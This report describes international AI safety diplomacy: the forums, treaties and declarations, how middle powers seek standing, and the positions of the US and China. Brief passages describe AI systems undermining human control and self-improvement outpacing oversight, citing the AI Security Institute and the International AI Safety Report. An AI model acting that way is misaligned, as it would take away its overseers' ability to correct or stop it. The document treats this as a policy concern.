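# How countries position themselves in international AI safety diplomacy

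## Where governments negotiate about AI, and the terms they use

AI safety diplomacy is negotiation between governments over the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. It took its present form in 2023. Governments now negotiate at a series of AI summits, at the United Nations, in groups of rich or large economies, through a European human rights body, in a new organisation based in Shanghai, and in direct talks between Washington and Beijing. They want these talks to reduce the risks from AI, and many also want standing, meaning how much other governments seek out, listen to or follow a country in AI negotiations.

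The United Kingdom has taken very different approaches under three prime ministers in three years. In November 2023 Rishi Sunak hosted the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park, and both the United States and China backed its declaration. In February 2025 Keir Starmer's government declined to sign the closing statement of the Paris summit, which more than 60 countries and international bodies endorsed. On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham proposed that the G20 group of large economies agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety in 2027 (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

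### The dangers under discussion

Misuse means deliberately using an AI system to cause harm. Sunak's examples in the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023) included chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, disinformation and fraud. An accident is harm that nobody intended, such as an AI agent wrecking a computer system that its owner had asked it to maintain. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The House of Lords Library, drawing on the International AI Safety Report of 2025, distinguishes passive loss of control, in which people stop properly overseeing the systems they use, from active loss of control, in which an AI system behaves in ways that undermine human control.

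In 2023 loss of control was the most remote of these worries. Sunak called it unlikely and extreme, told the public not to lose sleep over it, and said some experts thought it would never happen. Three years later Burnham put it at the centre of his proposal. He based this on a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The Straits Times described the letter in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, and the institute judged that "recursive" self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human involvement, had come much closer in recent months. It believed that capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee them, but remained "highly uncertain". It also found no reliable evidence that present safety techniques would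 be adequate for much more capable systems. Governments give this expert judgement very different weight.

### Why the talks are international

A handful of companies, mostly in the United States and China, build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Most other governments have no direct authority over these companies. Before making his proposal, Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind and planned to speak to the head of OpenAI. Anthropic and OpenAI are American. DeepMind, Britain's best-known AI laboratory, started in London in 2010, but the American company Google bought it in 2014. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) conclude in *From Turing to Tomorrow* that British leverage is limited because the country lacks Washington's direct influence over the industry, the European Union's power to shape markets, and China's economic weight.

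The harm can occur in any country. In late November 2026 a cyberattack forced Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, the ministry that pays state benefits, to take some services offline. Burnham told members of parliament that the attackers had used AI tools. Investigators had not yet identified them, according to the Associated Press in *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The case is therefore evidence that Britain is exposed to such attacks, but it offers little basis for judging which country's rules might have prevented this one. Still, a government in this position has reason to negotiate abroad, because if its market is too small to dictate terms to developers, it has to persuade the governments that can.

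The two leading powers, the United States and China, have their own reason to talk: each worries about how the other will interpret an AI failure or a military AI system. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said a new dialogue with Beijing was meant partly to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

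### The forums

Seven forums carry most of the negotiation. Their memberships overlap a good deal, and they differ most in what they can produce.

| Forum | Members | Output on AI | Latest and next meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summit series | Governments and companies that the host invites | Non-binding declarations; voluntary company commitments | New Delhi, February 2026; next in Geneva, 21–22 June 2027 |
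| G7 | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US, with the EU | Non-binding principles and a code of conduct for developers (2023) | Leaders meet every year under a rotating presidency |
| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Non-binding principles (2019); leaders' statements | Johannesburg, November 2025; next in Miami, December 2026 |
| United Nations | 193 states | Non-binding resolutions; the Global Digital Compact (2024) | The General Assembly opens a new session every September |
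| Council of Europe | 46 European states; others may join its AI convention | A treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Negotiators finished the treaty in 2024 |
| WAICO (World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization) | 38 signatory states, including China and Russia | A founding treaty; planned cooperation projects | Signing ceremony in Shanghai, 16 July 2026 |
| US–China talks | The two governments | Leaders' understandings; a channel for incident alerts | Shenzhen, 19 November 2026; next expected in Miami, December 2026 |

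The summit series is the only one of these that governments created with the most capable models in mind. It met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, and in New Delhi in February 2026. Switzerland will host the fifth summit, on the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The series has no founding treaty and no fixed membership. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of its early success to its regular schedule, because each meeting set a deadline for the next. In Seoul, for instance, AI companies promised to present their plans for managing severe risks by the time of the Paris summit.

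Companies, scholars and campaign groups attend many of these meetings, but governments make the decisions. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, follows several negotiations from agenda to final text and finds that in each one outsiders advise early and officials then bargain among themselves. In the negotiations on the Council of Europe's convention, the states closed the most sensitive stage to outsiders at the request of the United States, which did not want to reveal national positions. The host's officials often settle a summit text before the delegates arrive, as the Netherlands did for the first of a separate series of meetings on military AI, held in The Hague in 2023.

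How many of these forums a country can join depends on its wealth and region. Japan belongs to the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, and it helped draft the Council of Europe's convention as an observer. Togo has its own seat at the United Nations but takes part in the G20 only through the African Union. Togo signed the WAICO agreement on 31 July 2026, alongside Brunei, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Natorski describes the result as a paradox in which there are many frameworks, but only a few states take part continuously in the most important ones. Some groups have tried to involve more countries. The Hiroshima Process, which produced the G7's code of conduct, has a "Friends Group" of 54 states and the EU, but joining it does not give a country a seat in the G7.

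The talks between Washington and Beijing are the narrowest forum and have moved quickly in 2026. In September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up an AI safety channel. The White House said they had also agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), and American officials now often write "SI" where others write "AI". When the leaders met in Shenzhen in November, they agreed, by Bessent's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. The meeting produced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times article *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

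### Declarations and treaties

A declaration is a text that governments endorse politically but that creates no legal duty. The standard example is the Bletchley Declaration, which its 28 supporting participants could ignore without breaking international law. No parliament has to approve a declaration, so officials can finish one within the few months that a summit host has to prepare. Because declarations are not binding, each government can also decide what its endorsement requires at home. The G7's code of conduct explicitly allows different jurisdictions to apply it in their own ways.

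A treaty is a written agreement that is binding under international law on the states that consent to it. Whether a document is a treaty depends on whether the states meant to create legal obligations, not on its title. "Convention" usually means a treaty and "declaration" usually does not, but governments use "compact" and "agreement" for both binding and non-binding documents. The UN's Global Digital Compact is not legally binding, whereas the Agreement on the Establishment of WAICO is a treaty.

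The verb "sign" causes more confusion. In the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Sunak told the press that every nation at Bletchley had "signed" the declaration, and newspapers likewise write that Britain refused to "sign" in Paris. Both uses refer to political endorsement, whereas signing a treaty is normally only the first of three steps.

**Signature** is a state representative's formal support for the text of a treaty. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). If a treaty also requires ratification, signing does not yet bind the state to carry it out. In the meantime, under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the signatory must avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose.

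**Ratification** is the act by which a state accepts the treaty as binding, usually after approval at home. The Standing Committee of China's legislature decided to ratify the WAICO agreement on 6 November 2026, according to the title and dateline of Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). Some states instead use "acceptance", which has the same legal effect. Russia's government accepted the agreement by decree later that month and instructed its foreign ministry to notify China, according to Kazakov (2026), in *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*. China receives the notice as the treaty's depositary, the government that keeps the original text and the record of who has joined.

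**Entry into force** is when a treaty takes legal effect for the states that have accepted it. The treaty normally sets the condition, often a minimum number of ratifications, and one country's ratification is rarely enough. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, in September 1987, and it entered into force on 1 January 1989 after enough of them had ratified it. Three days after China decided to ratify the agreement establishing WAICO, a foreign ministry spokesman presented the decision as a sign of commitment to the continuing work of setting up the organization (Yicai, *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺*, 2026).

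### Safety, and everything else

Governments disagree about what these talks are for. The safety agenda covers severe harm from the most capable systems, including how to test them, who is told about incidents, and how people keep control. The wider agenda covers access to models, computing power and skills, economic growth and jobs, and rights such as privacy and equal treatment. The summits' titles reflect a shift from the safety agenda towards the wider one. Britain held an "AI Safety Summit", France an "AI Action Summit" with sessions on work and culture, and India an "AI Impact Summit" with a Sanskrit motto meaning welfare and happiness for all.

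Just before the Paris meeting, Velasco and colleagues argued against broadening the summit agenda. They said that no other forum was dedicated to the most capable systems, and that a broad programme would replace a small group of frontier developers with a much larger group of technology companies and bring in unrelated disputes such as the regulation of social media. They granted that a narrow programme can seem to focus on dangers and neglect benefits, so they proposed splitting the summit in two. A core group of countries and the leading AI companies would handle the governance of advanced AI, while a larger group would discuss how AI can serve the public interest.

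Such a proposal meets resistance because most of the world's states would fail three of the suggested entry criteria for the core group: national AI capability, legal authority over the companies that build the leading models, and a concentration of expert talent. The subject of a summit therefore largely determines whether these states have a say. They listen while others decide at a summit about safety alone, but at one about access they have something to ask for and can offer votes or endorsements in return.

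China has built its new organisation, WAICO, around that grievance. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, presented it as a response to calls from the Global South, the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific, to close the digital gap. The foreign ministry's spokesman promised to focus on practical cooperation and training for those countries. Yet in Shenzhen Xi spoke to Trump about preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control. India also mixes the two agendas. At the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025, its prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for a global compact with human oversight and "safety by design", and in the same speech invited the members to a summit on welfare, as The Telegraph India reported in *Modi urges global AI compact at G20 to curb misuse*. A government's agenda therefore depends on its audience as well as its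 convictions.

Some observers think the broad approach has worked better than its critics allow. In *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*, Turobov (2025) analysed 71 official G20 documents from 2016 to 2024, a period that included a pandemic and a war in Europe, and found no language of race, rivalry or competition in their treatment of AI. This is limited evidence of cooperation, because G20 members issue such documents by consensus, so any member can block hostile wording, and a government can accept courteous wording on AI while restricting chip exports to another member. The documents do show that countries as different as Saudi Arabia, Japan and Brazil can keep agreeing on general language about AI when it commits them to little.

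## What gives a country standing, and how middle powers seek it

Standing is the degree to which other governments seek out, heed or follow a country. It is harder to gain than agreement on a general sentence about AI, which every G20 member can accept without gaining influence over the others.

Political scientists study a broader version of this idea, which they call status. In *Status in World Politics* (2014), Deborah Larson, T. V. Paul and William Wohlforth describe status as what states collectively believe about a country's rank on the things they value, such as wealth, military strength, culture and diplomatic influence. A country's status shows in whether it belongs to a select group and how high it ranks within it. On this view, no government can award itself status, because status consists of other people's beliefs. Status is also relative, so once every rich country has an AI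 testing laboratory, having one no longer sets a country apart.

Beliefs about a country's status are hard to observe, so in *Fighting for Status* (2017) Jonathan Renshon measured status by where governments sent diplomats, assuming they chose countries they considered important. He found that states with less status than they would expect from their economic and military strength were more likely to start conflicts. For AI diplomacy, his method is more useful than his finding about war because it relies on what other governments do rather than on what a country's own ministers claim.

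### Signs of standing

| Sign | What it can show | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Invitations | Others want the country in the room | The host may invite nearly everyone |
| Drafting roles | Others trust the country to write or edit a shared text | The country may simply have offered to pay for the work |
| Followers | Governments join a project or copy an institution because this country began it | They may want the money, or may have planned the same thing already |
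| Wording adopted by others | The country's phrases or technical methods reappear in other governments' texts | Phrases that commit nobody to anything spread easily |

A sign of a country's standing is stronger when the other government has to give something up to provide it, such as the time of scarce experts or the goodwill of a third state. Sending a minister to a summit for a day is a weaker sign because it requires little sacrifice.

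Power is the means to bring about an outcome whether or not others agree. In AI, it consists of chips, models, money and legal authority over the leading companies. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable, offline. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes presidential advisers and business leaders fighting over the decision, and its account includes no foreign government.

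A country's reputation is what others expect it to do, judged from its past conduct. A good reputation can raise a country's standing, but a country can also have standing despite a poor one. A government that rejects every joint text will have a poor reputation as a partner, but others may still invite it to every meeting because a text without it would achieve little.

The United States is close to that position. It leads the world in AI power and has stepped back from some joint work. For example, no American nominee sits on the expert panel of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, though a Chinese one does. Other governments still seek Washington out because it has authority over companies whose models worry them. They also follow some of its technical work, such as the testing guidance described below. But the United States loses a say in the drafting by staying away. This case shows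 a weakness in the definition, because a very powerful state is sought after mostly for its power. Whether others heed and follow it is better evidence of standing.

Britain, by contrast, is a rich country with nuclear weapons but little direct power over frontier AI, yet outsiders rely on its testers. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and Anthropic released Mythos and Fable, both companies published documents describing the models' weaknesses. Transformer found that these documents list several vulnerabilities discovered by the British institute and none by its American counterpart. This is evidence of Britain's competence but only indirect evidence of its standing, which, as defined here, requires other governments to rely on it too. Some governments do rely on it for testing, and Burnham's G20 proposal will test whether they also listen to it on policy.

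### Technical expertise

The idea that AI could change the rank of smaller countries is older than the summits. In 2018 the research centre Perry World House wrote in *Artificial intelligence beyond the superpowers*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that smaller countries' choices about AI would affect both their power and their status. Although few of these countries can build a frontier model, several can afford to test one.

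Britain founded its AI safety institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025. AISI tests leading models before their release, works with developers to make the models safer, and briefs allied governments as well as British ministers. It has no power to regulate, so companies cooperate by choice.

Its American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has much less money than AISI. Britain's science ministry, DSIT (2025), set aside £66 million for AISI in 2025/26 and planned £60 million for each of the next four years. The American body received $10 million in fiscal year 2026, as it had in the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.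 That is about one-eighth of the British budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Transformer puts British funding at almost six times the American level, a lower ratio mainly because it adds a $10 million loan, spread over two years, to the American total. It also reports that AISI has more than three times as many staff.

Both governments plan to spend more. In October 2026 Britain promised AISI a further £120 million, as AFP reported in The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. In the United States, NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses the testing body, presented a request to raise the body's budget from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027. A bill in Congress would provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the body needs closer to $100 million, the only one of these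 US figures that exceeds what AISI already receives annually.

Money explains part of the difference in how much outsiders hear from the two bodies. Transformer describes the American staff as some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. But the White House removed a new director four days into the job in April 2026, and in mid-2026 the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments. By November the centre had no permanent leader, and two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had begun reporting informally to the White House. Critics quoted in the ABC News report fear that political officials could alter or mute its findings. Expertise brings a country standing only if foreign governments can read the findings and trust that political officials have not altered or muted them.

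AISI has also attracted partners. It leads the Alignment Project, a fund for research into making AI systems act as people intend. By early 2026 the fund had over £27 million for some 60 projects, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Companies clearly value the association, but AISI's authority rests on its independence, and a company whose models it tests is helping to pay for research it leads.

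The larger weakness is that most of the models worth testing belong to American companies, and British testers have access only by agreement. The export controls of June 2026 showed that the US government can withdraw such a model at short notice, so the testers' standing abroad depends partly on US decisions.

### The network of institutes

Other governments copied the British and American institutes. On 21 November 2024, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States launched a joint network in San Francisco. The Government of Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes it as building on a statement of intent from the Seoul summit six months earlier. Neither China nor India belongs. The network is a select group in Larson, Paul and Wohlforth's terms, and Kenya's membership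 is unusual for a country with little AI industry.

In December 2025 the network's members dropped "safety" from its title and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator. In the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, officials attributed the change to the need for measurement science to keep pace with the technology. They did not mention that the American member had already dropped "safety" from its own name. Removing a word that Washington disliked probably made it easier for the United States to stay. If so, Britain gained rank in a group that was moving towards American vocabulary.

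The network's members completed their first guidance document in 2026, around a meeting in Seoul. It advises outside organisations that test AI models to choose benchmarks for a clear purpose, run tests under comparable conditions, draw out everything a model can do before judging it, and keep proper logs. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance builds most notably on NIST AI 800-2, an American publication. Britain coordinates the network, but the United States has been more successful at getting its wording adopted.

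Smaller members also drafted guidance. Singapore's institute wrote about how to test a whole AI system as people use it, rather than the model alone. Canada's wrote about what testers should disclose and what they should withhold, such as details that would help someone build a weapon. France's advised testers who are short of staff and computing power to start from the decision their results will inform. Governments get these roles by employing good testers, even if they have no frontier company at home. But the subjects are technical, and members don't have to use the guidance.

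### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at Bletchley Park asked for a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI, and Britain commissioned it (PR Newswire, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026). Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the work. The first edition appeared in January 2025 and an interim update in October 2025 (Transformer, interview, *Yoshua Bengio*, 2026). Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition in February 2026, just before the New Delhi summit.

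More than 100 experts contributed. Twenty-nine countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, each nominated someone to an advisory panel. The panel comments on drafts, but the writers have full discretion over the content and do not recommend policies. AISI runs the secretariat together with Mila, an AI institute in Quebec. Britain therefore pays for much of the work but does not control the conclusions.

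Giving up that control helps explain why the panel has nominees from China, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Indonesia as well as from Britain's allies. China's nomination is the strongest evidence of this, since China is outside the network of institutes and has less reason to please Britain. A government gives up little by lending an expert, and the decision is easier still because it doesn't have to commit to anything.

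There is some evidence that governments heed the result. The Australian Government's *International AI safety report 2026* page presents the findings to Australian readers and names the country's panel member. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote a foreword alongside his British counterpart's, in which he accepted the evidence and pressed India's own agenda. He endorsed practical steps such as testing models and setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but added that for the Global South safety is closely tied to inclusion, and that fair access to computing power and data is also essential.

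Britain is no longer alone in backing international scientific assessment of AI, as the United Nations now has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the second edition of the International AI Safety Report to risks at the frontier, leaving out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm, partly to complement the UN panel's work. Bengio expected no treaties from the New Delhi summit, but told Transformer that countries can also coordinate informally and that summits help them do so.

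### Singapore as a meeting ground

Singapore offers rivals a place to meet. In April 2025 it hosted a conference of more than 100 people, including researchers from American and Chinese institutions. They produced the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, which sorts the open problems into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release. Research priorities are easier to agree on than prohibitions. The scientists also attended in their own right, so the document did not commit their governments, but few other countries could have drawn both American and Chinese researchers.

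The city-state's other assets support this role. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) cites its undersea cables, its large data centres and its Model AI Governance Framework, a voluntary guide for companies that dates from 2019 and that industry groups have adopted. Singapore works with the United States, China and the EU on separate subjects without aligning generally with any of them. Since its strengths lie in rules, software and services, it can change partners more easily than a country whose wealth is in chip factories.

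### Could a middle power broker between rivals?

Ha-Chi Tran, a researcher at the London School of Economics, goes further and argues that countries like Singapore can gain influence over AI governance itself. The argument has five steps.

1. Nobody can fully explain how a large AI model reaches its outputs. Even complete access to its weights, the numbers it learned in training, may not reveal why it gave a particular answer, and the methods for explaining answers sometimes contradict one another.
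2. Companies and governments also have reasons to keep models closed, among them commercial advantage and national security.
3. Regulators therefore check procedures in place of inner workings. They turn to tests, audits, certificates and disclosure rules, much as drug regulators use clinical trials to judge medicines whose mechanism nobody fully understands. Authority passes to whoever runs these checks.
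4. The United States and China cannot credibly verify each other's AI capabilities or promises.
5. Some middle powers have technical skill and close ties to both. Tran calls them technological swing states. Because each rival has some reason to trust them, they can certify, mediate and translate between the two, and this gives them influence.

The account of opacity in the first two steps is well supported, but the argument is weaker on mutual verification. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's mandate includes evaluating the capabilities and security flaws of "adversary" systems. It has already assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, and needed no intermediary to do so. A broker would be useful only for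 what neither side can download: unreleased models, military systems, and promises about how each government will use them.

Those are also the hardest things to show an outsider. The broker must see enough to vouch for a system, while the inspected country must feel sure that nothing secret will reach its rival. Good relations with both governments qualify a country to be the broker, but they also give each government reason to suspect it.

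Tran's three cases do not settle the matter. South Korea won American waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying US equipment to their chip plants in China. Its leverage came from the world's need for its memory chips, and it certified nothing. By mid-2025 the Trump administration was signalling that it might revoke the waivers. India used its 2023 G20 presidency to put development and inclusion into the group's language on AI. That is good evidence of adopted wording, but it did not involve checking anyone's systems. Singapore has the auditing frameworks that the theory requires, and companies and neighbouring countries use them.

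Acceptance by a rival would mean, for example, that Washington took a Singaporean audit in place of its own before lifting a restriction on a Chinese model, or that Beijing let Korean inspectors report to the Americans on a Chinese data centre. None of the three cases includes such a step. CAISI's mandate is at odds with such steps, since it requires the centre to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology and to help ensure US dominance of international standards. Beijing has founded WAICO, and the two governments have set up their own channel for AI incidents.

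The Safety Report is the closest thing to a referee shared by the United States and China, but only China sent a nominee to the 2026 panel. The report's writers also review published research and do not inspect models. Tran disclaims a full causal theory and calls the work an initial exploration, and the argument is best read as a forecast. Neither Washington nor Beijing can easily check, for example, whether the other keeps to the Shenzhen understanding on military AI, and if they ever want proof, they may need a third party to provide it.

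### Rival advice to middle powers

Other writers doubt that middle powers should make influence over AI diplomacy their first aim. They take dependence on foreign AI as given and ask how these countries can cope with it.

*How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), from the London research institute Chatham House, recommends "sovereign AI", meaning strategies that let a country influence, develop and use AI in line with its own interests. It offers four ways to do this. A country can specialise in one link of the supply chain, as the Netherlands has through ASML, the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing chips. It can align with one superpower, as the United Arab Emirates did when it offered capital and energy to the American Stargate data-centre project in return for access to advanced models. It can share costs and rules with neighbours, as EU countries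 do. Or it can hedge, as Japan does by buying American chips and cloud services while funding its own Japanese-language models.

Chatham House identifies drawbacks to each strategy. Countries that specialize need heavy investment and must stop foreign buyers from acquiring their best firms, as Britain failed to do with DeepMind. Countries that align with a patron suffer if its priorities shift. Countries that act as a group need trust and discipline. Those that hedge need rare technical skill and may arouse suspicion on every side.

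The advice is an incomplete guide to standing. Aligning and hedging may make a country safer, but they give other governments little reason to listen to it. Specialising gives them more reason, but few countries can build a company like ASML, and a country that holds a bottleneck also attracts pressure from those who depend on it, as South Korea's experience with its waivers suggests.

In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that seeking sovereignty may be a mistake for middle powers, which they define as countries with substantial institutions and industry but no ability to develop frontier AI. They think these countries have lost the race to build it but can still win the race to use it well in government and business. In the summary published by the Foundation for American Innovation, they warn against half measures, closed borders and "waiting for a sovereign solution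 that never arrives". They want governments to reshape public services around AI, find a valuable position in the new economy, and work out how to support citizens as income moves from workers to owners of capital and from their own country to the countries that build AI.

This plan depends on steady access to other countries' models. Leicht and Ball list durable guarantees of access among the unanswered questions. Four months after they published, the controls on Mythos and Fable made that question urgent. A country that has rebuilt its tax office or hospitals around an American model has more to lose if Washington cuts off access. Adoption can also make a country richer without making it more influential.

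An essay from Forethought, a research organisation studying the transition to very advanced AI, addresses the access problem. Its author expects American companies to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, and fears that this would leave allies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea powerless. In the author's view, these allies' main asset is that the United States needs them to stay ahead of China, so they should bargain in two stages.

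In the first stage, middle powers would use their economic weight to secure the same commercial access to frontier AI as American firms, and comparable access for their armed forces. They could host AI companies' data centres, buy shares in the companies, adopt their products so widely that cutting off access would hurt the sellers, and back American foreign policy. Under this proposal, their only alternative if Washington refused access would be to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and they should be ready to do so. Later, they might demand the means to disable American data centres if the United States broke the deal.

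The second stage is a fallback in case the United States becomes too powerful to bargain with. Middle powers would press for a superintelligence designed to refuse any order to crush them. The author concedes that outsiders would struggle to verify this design, and that a truly binding version would require the United States to permanently hand political and military control to an AI system, which Americans might find insane. The author also expects the allies' leverage to shrink the longer they wait.

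A reader commenting under the essay raises the most damaging doubt, which is whether middle powers would remain a bloc or each make its own deal with Washington. The threat to supply China works only if the main suppliers make it together. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea look to the United States for protection against China, so each has a strong incentive to accept a private offer. Governments have so far tended to make separate deals. Seoul negotiated waivers for its own companies, and Abu Dhabi traded money and energy for access. Some advocates propose a treaty to hold a group of middle powers together, but a government that signed one would still have to believe that the others would keep to it if Washington offered them separate deals.

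## The positions of the United States and China

The United States and China each want other countries to build on their AI, and each pursues that commercial aim through foreign policy. Washington controls access to the strongest models and opposes international regulation. Beijing promotes Chinese models that anyone can download, and it wants the United Nations to lead on rules. Since May 2026 the two governments have also been negotiating about the technology's dangers.

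### American AI for export

The United States set out its position on 23 July 2025, when the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. Most of the plan concerns domestic industry, but its last part covers diplomacy. The administration wanted American companies to sell allies "full-stack" packages, which combine chips, models, software and technical standards, and Trump signed an executive order the same day to start the export programme. Officials reasoned that countries unable to buy American AI would buy it from a rival. A country that builds on a supplier's technology also tends to adopt its standards, which are expensive to replace. Washington could therefore influence how other countries use AI without negotiating rules.

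In the plan, the administration complained that some international bodies where governments negotiate AI rules had promoted burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct, and it told officials to counter Chinese influence there. Vice President JD Vance had made a similar case in Paris that February. The United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later, but its officials have continued to object. In September 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, wrote that the United States supported dialogue on super intelligence but would not let it "drift toward global governance". Washington has also asked the G20 not to govern AI, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). The White House sent a senior adviser to the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, who spoke about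 adoption and economic growth, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

The United States joins international groups but prefers to convene them itself. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a partnership to secure supplies of semiconductors, AI and rare earths, with a non-binding declaration. Ten new partners, including the European Union, Germany and the Netherlands, joined at its second summit on 25 and 26 June 2026, bringing the signatories to 24. The United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement in favour of a pro-growth approach to AI. The State Department offers grants of $1 million to $50 million for related projects, starting with a pilot in Panama's ports to speed up shipments of chips and minerals. Some partners may have joined for the money or the supplies, so the membership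 list may overstate their agreement with US policy. Still, the United States has found signatories for its own texts while refusing those of others.

Trump's statements in the autumn of 2026 are harder to reconcile. As Xi's visit to Washington ended in September, Trump said the United States would not slow AI down. He put the American lead over China at a year or more and said he did not want to open the technology up to Beijing, CBS News reported. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA, the US government's broadcaster. He also called AI almost completely good, with some bad elements that people have to watch. Yet the same day Fox News reported him as saying that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The next day he told reporters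 at the White House that he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails, the two of us".

These statements are consistent if Trump objects only to rules that many governments write together. Kratsios's position also allows for an arrangement between Washington and Beijing, but not one in which India or France would have a vote. Domestic politics may also explain the statements. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that voters from both parties had opposed unrestricted building of data centres in that month's midterm elections, and that a series of technology outages had led Trump to replace the White House cyber director. Both explanations may be true. Other governments still do not know what a guardrail would require, because the White House gave no details of its content, its timing or how the two countries would apply it.

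### Access to models as leverage

The United States can cut off foreign access to the AI it exports. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to a new model before release and states that it creates no licensing requirement. Within two weeks, the Commerce Department issued a much stronger order against Anthropic. It cut off every foreign user of Fable and Mythos, according to The Next Web's *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (2026). America's allies lost access at the same time as its rivals. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare dates the models' return to 1 July.

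The G7 leaders met in Évian, France, from 15 to 17 June, while the models were offline. China was absent, but France had invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies to a working lunch. Leaders discussed giving "trusted partners" access to leading American models. Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for an American-led coalition to set international rules, an idea that Canada supported. According to The Next Web, the Global South had no say in the trusted-partner idea, although France had included India, Kenya, Brazil and Egypt in the summit's discussions.

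American leverage over access to AI depends on other countries having few alternatives. The UN's scientific panel on AI reported in July that the United States holds about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. American companies can serve foreign customers only as long as Washington allows it. Banning all foreigners is a clumsy way to use that power because it punishes friends along with enemies. A list of trusted partners would let Washington grant or refuse access country by country, and a government that wanted to be on the list might agree to match American chip controls or drop a rule that American companies dislike.

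So far this is mostly a possibility. Tanner and colleagues' account of Évian includes commitments on children's safety and discussions of supply chains, incident sharing and infrastructure, but no scheme for access. Washington may also have acted against Anthropic only for security reasons, in which case the pressure on allies was a side effect.

The order also undermined the export strategy, which relies on other countries depending on American technology. Kerry argued in a July commentary that the embargo had badly damaged the administration's hopes of exporting American AI. The evidence from the following weeks is mixed. The EU, Germany and the Netherlands joined Pax Silica while the two models were still offline, so the order did not drive them away immediately. They may already have decided to join before the order, or the shutdown may have made them more eager to align with Washington.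 Any longer-term loss of trust would appear in government purchases over several years.

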